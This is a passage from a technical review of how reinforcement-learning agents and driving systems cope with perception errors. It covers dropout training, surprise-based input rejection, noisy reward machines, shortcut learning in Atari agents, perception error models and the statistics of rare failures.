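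A more basic problem is that the description of the experiment does not explain its result. Akin and colleagues write that each agent acts only on its own observations after training, and that the agents do not send messages. The agent that sees would then have no way to learn where the beacon is, yet the pair succeeded in 91.4% of episodes. If the agents shared their inputs during the test, the setting was easier than described. The result is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment with the sharing made explicit.

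To isolate the effect of memory, a tester has to give the memoryless agent the same network size, pretraining and exposure to failures. Longer bursts of missed frames would then show how long the memory lasts. The tester can also train a small network to predict the missing ball's true position from the agent's hidden state. After three missed frames, the last known position is wrong by three pixels on each axis, so the prediction needs a smaller error than that to show that the agent is tracking the ball's motion.

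### Training with failures

Training an agent with missing inputs can teach it to use its memory and can stop it from relying too heavily on one source of information. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a way to do this with several sensors. For each step of training data, the program masks a random selection of sensors, from none to all but one, with each number equally likely. With three cameras, it masks none, one or two, so each camera is missing a third of the time on average.

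This masking slowed early learning on six navigation and driving tasks but left final scores similar or slightly higher. The comparison consists of learning curves, so it indicates how masking affects learning but not how much it helps when a sensor fails.

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) measured both on a real two-armed robot. The robot learned by imitating 100 demonstrations of each task, so the results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning. Its policy received images from three cameras, motor current readings and a written instruction.

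Their method works as follows.

1. Measure what share of the policy's attention goes to each type of input.
2. In a random subset of the training samples, set the type with the largest share to zero. The size of this subset rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends.
3. Add a term to the training objective that rewards an even spread of attention.

In the failure test, the program had a 10% chance of masking all three cameras each time the policy planned its next short sequence of actions. The table shows the number of successes in five trials for each task and condition.

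| Task | Ordinary training, all inputs | Ordinary training, vision loss | Targeted dropout, all inputs | Targeted dropout, vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Closing a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Folding a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Throwing away trash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unplugging a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

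Under vision loss, the difference between 15 and 2 successes in 30 trials is too large to attribute to chance variation between trials. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that size would appear less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. But the trials did not cover repeated training runs, so they do not show how much the results would change if either method were trained again.

The totals show no sign that training with dropout reduced performance when all inputs worked. On the zipper task, however, the robot trained with dropout failed to grasp the pull tab in all five attempts, while the robot trained without it succeeded in three. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make a precise grasp harder, which is plausible, but five trials are too few to tell. If both policies were equally able to close the zipper, a split of three successes to none would still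 occur about one time in six.

A cruder form of dropout lowered the success rate much more than targeted dropout did. Shikada and colleagues trained another policy by removing a randomly chosen type of input, without the term that evens out attention. With every input working, it succeeded in only four of 30 trials, and three of those successes were with the plug. By the end of training, 95% of its attention was back on vision, compared with 37% for targeted dropout. The two methods differ in both the choice of input and the extra term, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. They also did not test this policy under vision loss.

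Training with one pattern of failures may also not prepare an agent for another. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, removed one of a simulated robot's two cameras for the whole attempt. They tested one existing type of policy with and without dropout training, on three sets of tasks and with each camera missing in turn. The dropout version did worse in five of the six cases. The largest gap was between a 0.4% success rate with dropout and 20.4% without it. Without results for the same policies with both cameras working, we cannot tell whether dropout made the policy worse in general or only failed to help with a lost camera.

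Their own method rebuilds the missing camera's features from similar demonstrations, and succeeded in 44 to 73% of attempts. But it uses camera images only at the start of each attempt, to choose a demonstration whose actions it then replays. A camera failure can therefore affect which demonstration is chosen, but not the replay. An agent could not play Pong this way, because the ball and the opponent do not repeat a recorded game.

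A policy trained with failures can perform worse when there are none. If its input does not show whether a report is complete, it has to choose one action that suits both complete and incomplete reports. In Pong, that might mean staying near the middle in case an unseen ball is coming. A "not seen" flag lets the policy respond differently to each, but it still has to learn both responses with the same network and the same amount of training.

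### Rejecting reports that look wrong

An agent with a world model can also compare each input with what it expected. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* measures surprise as the divergence

KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ],

where p is the model's prediction from memory and q its estimate after the new input xₜ arrives. In an agent with several sensors, the program keeps the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise. Trying every combination of six sensors would take up to 64 evaluations. The program instead ranks the sensors by their individual surprise and drops them in that order, which takes at most 12 and gives similar results.

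This method uses the dropout training described above, so that switching off a sensor does not cause surprise. As more sensors failed in simulated driving, it kept higher scores than an agent that had dropout training but could not choose among sensors. This suggests that choosing which sensors to use helps beyond the training alone. However, one sensor always stayed unaffected, so the agent always had a reliable one to choose.

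With a single sensor, the agent rejects an input if the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations from normal. It then acts on the model's prediction until it accepts an input again. This method scored highest for every type of noise tested on a four-lane driving task. The share of corrupted frames generally mattered more than how badly each frame was corrupted.

On the same task, the study also trained a classifier to recognise frames with random pixel noise, and used it instead of surprise to decide which frames to reject. With 75% of frames corrupted by that noise, the agent scored 572 with the classifier and 242 with surprise. When glare replaced the noise, it scored −578 with the classifier and 100 with surprise. The scores varied widely between episodes, but a tester should clearly include errors that the designer did not train for.

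For an agent that acts on object features, rejection is most useful against false or displaced objects, because a blank entry already shows that an object is missing. The redrawing check ignores an input's history, so it would probably accept a false ball in an ordinary part of the Pong screen. Surprise depends on that history, so a ball that jumps from (121, 100) to (60, 90) in one step would stand out.

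But an agent that rejects surprising reports may also ignore a real event it did not expect, such as a shark entering the screen. The comparison without failures should therefore include rare events, and the tester should count how many correct reports the agent rejects.

### Adding pixels beside the object features

When a detector misses the ball, the ball is usually still in the image, so an agent that receives raw pixels as well as object features can in principle find it. One network encodes the image, and the policy acts on this encoding combined with the object features. OC-STORM has such a visual module, which Zhang and colleagues switched off for their zeroing test.

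No published experiment described here compares the same agent with and without pixels while its objects go missing. The closest is by Becker and Neumann, who repeated their test with missing images but gave the agents some measurements at every step. In a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, for example, it always knew the cup's position but had to find the ball in the occasional images. Both world models did better with the extra measurements, even though these did not cover the ball.

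If the agent still receives pixels during the test, the tester cannot tell how well it copes with missing object features. The following returns are invented examples for two Pong agents, one trained with both pixels and object features and the other with object features alone.

| | No objects missing | Ball missing on 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Object features and pixels | 20 | 18 |
| Object features only | 19 | 5 |

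The agent that also receives pixels loses only 2 points when detections are missed, while the agent without them loses 14, so the pixels make up for most of the missing object information. The 2-point loss therefore doesn't show that the policy handles missed detections well. If the agent with pixels lost nothing, it might be ignoring its object features. Blanking all of them would show how well it plays from pixels alone.

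An agent trained with pixels may perform worse when they are switched off simply because the input is unfamiliar. To measure the effect of the object channel alone, the tester therefore has to train an agent without pixels, as in the second row. The tester should leave the pixels on when checking how a finished agent will behave in use.

As the Frostbite agents showed, pixels help only if the agent has learned to use them. Blanking object features during training, while leaving the pixels on, would give the agent a reason to learn this. Even then, pixels may be a poor substitute for a good detector because their resolution is limited. In the usual 84-by-84 image, Pong's ball is only about one pixel wide and less than two high.

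The two inputs also have to fail independently. If one camera supplies both the pixels and the detector and drops 5% of its frames, the agent loses both inputs on those frames. If each input had its own camera, and the cameras failed independently at the same rate, the agent would lose both on only 0.25% of frames. A test that blanks only the object features simulates a detector that misses an object, but not a camera that stops working.

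### When a memory keeps a false reading

Memory can also make an error last longer than the fault that caused it. Some agents track their progress through a task with a reward machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. In a task of fetching coffee and taking it to an office, for example, the reward machine moves to its second stage when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and the agent then follows a different policy. The agent relies on a labelling function to turn its observations into events such as "reached the coffee". In a real system, a vision model might supply these events.

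In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) used correct readings to train ten agents on each of two grid-world tasks, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a sign shows which symbol to collect, and sometimes in which room. At a noise level of 30%, the program altered 30% of the readings by removing one event or replacing it with a random one.

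| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

At 30% noise, success fell by nearly 40% in CookieWorld and by under 4% in SymbolWorld. The SymbolWorld agents are still vulnerable to noise because they depend heavily on one reading, the first sight of the sign. If the program replaces a symbol on the sign with another at that moment, the machine moves to the stage for the wrong target, and the agent pursues that target even if every later reading is correct. All the failures in SymbolWorld ended at the wrong symbol, after about as many steps as a success. Random noise seldom causes this error at that moment, so the average loss stays small.

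In CookieWorld, every failed episode ran to the limit of 500 steps, while successful ones at 30% noise took 41 steps on average. A likely explanation is that the machine entered a stage that did not match the game, and the agent could not get back. If the noise had only slowed the agents down, many of the failed episodes should have succeeded well before the limit.

Raising the noise level is therefore a poor way to find this weakness. A tester can instead inject one false reading at a chosen moment, keep every later reading correct, and record whether the agent recovers and how long it takes. Repeating this at each stage of the task shows which readings matter most. An agent with a recurrent memory needs the same test, because its memory can store a false ball as easily as a real one.

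Keeping a probability for each stage should help, because the agent then does not commit fully to one stage on a doubtful reading. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, found that the obvious way to update these probabilities can also go wrong. In their example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite, a worthless, similar-looking mineral. It gives one cell a 60% chance of containing gold, but the cell actually contains pyrite.

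A robot that treats anything above 50% as certain will dig there once, then leave to deliver pyrite as if it were gold. If it keeps probabilities but treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold after n digs in that cell is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, or 60% after one dig, 84% after two and 99% after five, even though the later digs add no information. Similarly, a vision system that mistakes the score for a paddle will repeat the error, so ten identical reports should not make the agent ten times as confident.

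Li and colleagues propose training a model to estimate the current stage directly from the whole history. Such a model can learn that repeated digs in one place add no information. Of the three methods they analyse, only this one can give correct beliefs in general when the agent cannot observe the whole environment.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) go further and learn the reward machine itself from noisy readings. Their agent keeps a belief about its current stage and learns a new machine when its experience no longer seems to fit the old one. It did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines and better than agents whose only memory was a recurrent network. These agents trained with noise, so the results do not show whether an agent trained on correct readings would recover from a single false one.

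## What a passed test says about reliability

A degradation curve shows how an agent's average return changes with the miss rate. Reliability is a stronger claim, that the agent will rarely fail badly in use with the errors its own vision system makes. A remedy can flatten the curve without making the agent reliable, because the curve averages many situations where a miss is harmless with a few where it is disastrous.

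### Detectors that fail in particular situations

Random blanking hides an object equally often in every situation, but real detectors lose small, overlapping or partly hidden objects more often than others. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that Cutie, OC-STORM's tracker, may lose one of the Mantis Lords, a group of identical enemies in the game Hollow Knight, during a fight.

The agent's play affects how often identical enemies appear together. For example, a second identical enemy might join a fight only after the player has beaten the first. A weak agent would rarely get that far, so the tracker would seldom have to tell the two apart. As the agent improved, the tracker's miss rate would rise even though the tracker had not changed.

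Driving simulations show that behaviour can strongly affect risk. In the pedestrian test by Piazzoni and colleagues, the car with a camera-only front end nearly always came within a metre of the pedestrian. When they also put a slow vehicle ahead of the car, it came that close to an obstacle in only 59.0% of runs. They attribute the improvement to the car driving more slowly when it had two obstacles to avoid.

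The average miss rate is not enough to judge reliability. In an invented example, a car drives for 1,000 steps per episode with an obstacle always in view. It gets dangerously close to the obstacle ten times, for five steps each time, and avoids a collision if it detects the obstacle on at least one of those five steps. Detector A misses the obstacle equally often throughout the episode, while detector B misses it only during these close encounters.

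| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate during encounters (5% of steps) | 2% | 40% |
| Miss rate on other steps | 2% | 0% |
| Average miss rate | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of missing all five steps of an encounter | 0.02⁵, or 3 in a billion | 0.4⁵, or 1.0% |
| Episodes with a collision | 3 in 100 million | 9.8% |

The last row of the table is 1 − (1 − c)¹⁰, where c is the chance of a collision in one encounter. The table assumes that misses are independent. If detector B's misses came in bursts that covered whole encounters, 40% of encounters would end in a collision, and only 0.6% of episodes would have no collisions.

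Blanking the obstacle at random on 2% of steps imitates detector A. An agent could pass that test almost perfectly and still crash in 10% of episodes with detector B. A more cautious agent that had two encounters per episode would crash in only 2% of episodes with detector B, and the detector's average miss rate would be 0.4%. A miss rate measured with one agent may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same agent after retraining.

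A more realistic test would use a separate miss rate for each type of situation, measured while the agent plays. Useful ways to group situations include the distance to the nearest obstacle, the amount of overlap between objects and the number of identical objects.

Testing with random failures also does not measure how well an agent withstands deliberately chosen ones. An attacker who can hide the obstacle for five steps will hide it during an encounter, and random misses rarely cover a whole encounter.

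### How many episodes it takes to find a rare failure

If an agent has a 0.001 probability of a critical failure on each step, independently of the other steps, its probability of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. About 63% of 1,000-step episodes therefore contain at least one critical failure. To keep that share below 1%, the probability per step must be below about 0.00001.

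A tester has to reason in the other direction, from the observed episodes to the unknown failure rate. If a share f of episodes contains a critical failure, the probability of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

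| Episodes, all without a critical failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per episode |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the pedestrian test, even 500 lidar runs without a dangerous approach are compatible with one in about every 170 such encounters.

A mean return over 10 episodes is even weaker evidence. Suppose a Pong agent normally scores about 20 but collapses to −21 in 1% of episodes. A 10-episode test has about a 90% chance of containing no collapse. The collapses lower the agent's true mean by only about 0.4 points, much less than the standard error of a 10-episode mean, which is 1.9 points if the standard deviation between episodes is 6. Several of the published failure tests used 10 episodes or runs per condition, which can be enough to detect a large average loss but not to rule out rare collapses.

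If one of 300 episodes contains a critical failure, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. A tester who then fixes the cause has to start counting again, because the earlier episodes tested a different agent.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and only if the episodes are independent. If the game, the detector and the policy are all deterministic, 300 episodes from the same starting position will be identical. Varying the starting position avoids this. The bound for one trained agent doesn't apply to other agents trained in the same way.

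When the dangerous situation is rare, the tester can start episodes just before it. Suppose a certain kind of encounter occurs in one episode out of 100. If the tester starts 300 episodes at the encounter and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per encounter. For failures of this kind, that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, per ordinary episode. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure to reach the same bound. The calculation requires a good estimate of how often the encounter occurs, and starting positions like those the agent reaches by itself.

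### Agents that fail with perfect perception

An agent can also fail when nothing is missing from its object report. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Atari games and tested them on altered versions. Their software, HackAtari, rewrites the game's memory to recolour objects, stop cars or remove enemies. Most of the changes should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

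The table compares a standard pixel agent with one that saw images with everything except the objects masked out. OCAtari supplied the objects, and the test added no perception errors. Each agent's score summarises 30 episodes. The human players were not experts.

| Game and change | Pixel agent | Object-mask agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | −3 → −1 |
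| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 8 → 10 |
| River Raid, different colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | Not tested |
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 1,656 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

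The object-mask agent coped much better with new colours. It still lost more than half its score in Breakout, perhaps because these masks keep the objects' original colours. An agent that receives only coordinates can't be misled by colour. But OCAtari can find objects from the game's memory whatever their colour, while a real detector might fail to recognise a red boxer. The results therefore show that the policy copes with recolouring, but they don't show whether a complete system with a detector would.

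Changes to the game itself gave different results. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, which is trivial when the cars are stopped. Yet stopping them took the object-mask agent from 33 crossings to none. It may have learned to time its moves by the traffic, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. IMPALA, a pixel agent with a different network and training method, scored 33 with moving cars and 35 with stopped ones. Receiving objects was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for coping with this change. The most robust object-based agents, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of 15 altered games.

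The human results come from 128 people, who each played one game. They improved in 13 of the 15 games, which is good evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder. The comparison with the agents is less fair because people played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and the sample instruction page for Freeway told them that the cars would be stopped.

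An agent can play Pong well for the wrong reason. It can win nearly every point in training by using the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball's height, and nothing in the reward favours watching the ball. HackAtari breaks the link between the paddle and the ball's height by holding the opponent still while the ball flies towards the agent. In the earlier study of object-centric attention, the object-vector agent lost every point after this change, but Blüml and colleagues found that an object-mask agent still scored 20. They suggest that agents rely on whichever clue is simplest to extract. The masked images go through a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels. This may favour the ball because the ball touches the agent's paddle when the agent returns it.

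Maps of the parts of the screen that influence a decision don't reveal the problem. Blüml and colleagues report that these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to use all three sensibly.

This shortcut could make a missed-detection test misleading. If an agent gets the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, blanking the ball barely affects its play, so its degradation curve for the ball is nearly flat. A tester might attribute this to memory, even though the agent would lose to an unfamiliar opponent with every object in view. Repeating the blanking test against the opponent that stops would show whether the agent relies on memory or on the paddle.

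### Models of a real detector's errors

Driving researchers have developed a more realistic alternative to random blanking, the perception error model. It takes the simulator's true object list, W, and returns the list that a particular vision system would be likely to report:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E,

where E is the perception error. *CoPEM* (2022) describes a model with two parts for each condition, such as a zone around the car. One part determines whether the vision system detects an object, and the other determines the errors in the object's reported properties.

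The simulator then doesn't need realistic sensor data or the detector itself, so a tester can do the thousands of runs needed to find rare failures. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that models of lidar detectors reduced the computation needed for a simulated driving task while keeping the simulation accurate, judged by how the car drove and how well it perceived objects.

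Piazzoni and colleagues set the errors by hand in their 2020 experiments. The model they later fitted to recorded drives has seven parameters for each combination of zone and visibility. Two are the probabilities of the two-state Markov model, and five describe the position errors. Some zones contain few recorded objects, so the fitting method pulls their parameter values towards those of neighbouring zones. This reduces noise, but it could hide a failure that occurs only in one rarely visited zone.

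The model can remove or displace real objects but never adds false ones, so it cannot test whether the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. It also treats any report within 10 metres of the real object as a match, so a pedestrian reported nine metres from the true position counts as a detection with a large position error, not a miss.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider such a model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real vision system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. It is easier to check that the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones, but Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably less effective. It could miss the kind of difference that separates detectors A and B.

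*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) instead looks for a detection score that predicts safety better than standard accuracy scores do. Its metric, USC, applies simple geometric constraints to the boxes the detector reports. The study compared USC with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what it detects next. But Piazzoni and colleagues argue that no score suits every driving policy, because one policy may handle false detections well and wrong classes badly, while another does the opposite.

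### From a confusion matrix to a probability of success

For a simple enough system, a tester can calculate the probability of success without running episodes. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts this calculation from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a vision system assigns each label to each type of object.

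In their example, a car approaches a pavement with a pedestrian on it and has to stop in the last cell of the road before the pedestrian. The vision system classifies the scene on every step:

| Label when a pedestrian is present | Probability | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | Slows down in order to stop in the right cell |
| Other object | 2/15 | Slows to a speed of 1 and keeps going |
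| Nothing | 3/15 | Speeds up, or stays at its maximum speed |

The method turns this table into a Markov chain, whose states are the car's possible positions and speeds. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all labels that make the controller take that step:

P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x), over all labels y that lead from s to s′.

Here x is what is really on the pavement, and C(y, x) is the probability that the vision system labels it y. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probability of success is the sum of the probabilities of the successful paths.

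A car that starts at a speed of 2 with just enough room to stop has to slow to 1 on the first step. It does so if the label is "pedestrian" or "other object", which has a probability of 12/15. On the second step, it stops only if the label is "pedestrian", which has a probability of 10/15. The probability of success is therefore 12/15 × 10/15, or 53%.

At a starting speed of 10, the car has to slow down on nine steps in a row and then stop:

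(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

The paper gives this result as 0.895, but the formula gives 0.0895. A vision system that recognises the pedestrian on two-thirds of steps lets the car stop correctly in about 9% of attempts.

The calculation assumes that the scene does not change, that the controller treats each label as correct, that error rates are the same at every distance, and that errors on different steps are independent. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the vision system instead chose one label at the start and repeated it on every step, the confusion matrix would be the same, but the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which would be 67% of the time.

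This car needs a suitable label on every step, so persistent errors help it by falling in the same few attempts. They harm the car with detector B, which needs only one detection per encounter, because a single burst of errors can cover all five steps. A tester can model this persistence by adding the previous label to the state and estimating how often each label follows another. Separate confusion matrices for different distances would account for a detector that improves as the car approaches.

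Using this method, Badithela and colleagues also found that a more sensitive detector, with higher recall for pedestrians but lower precision, made the car more likely to stop both for a real pedestrian and when there was none. Neither maximising recall nor maximising precision satisfied both requirements, so the choice of detection threshold depends on how often each situation occurs and how serious each mistake is.
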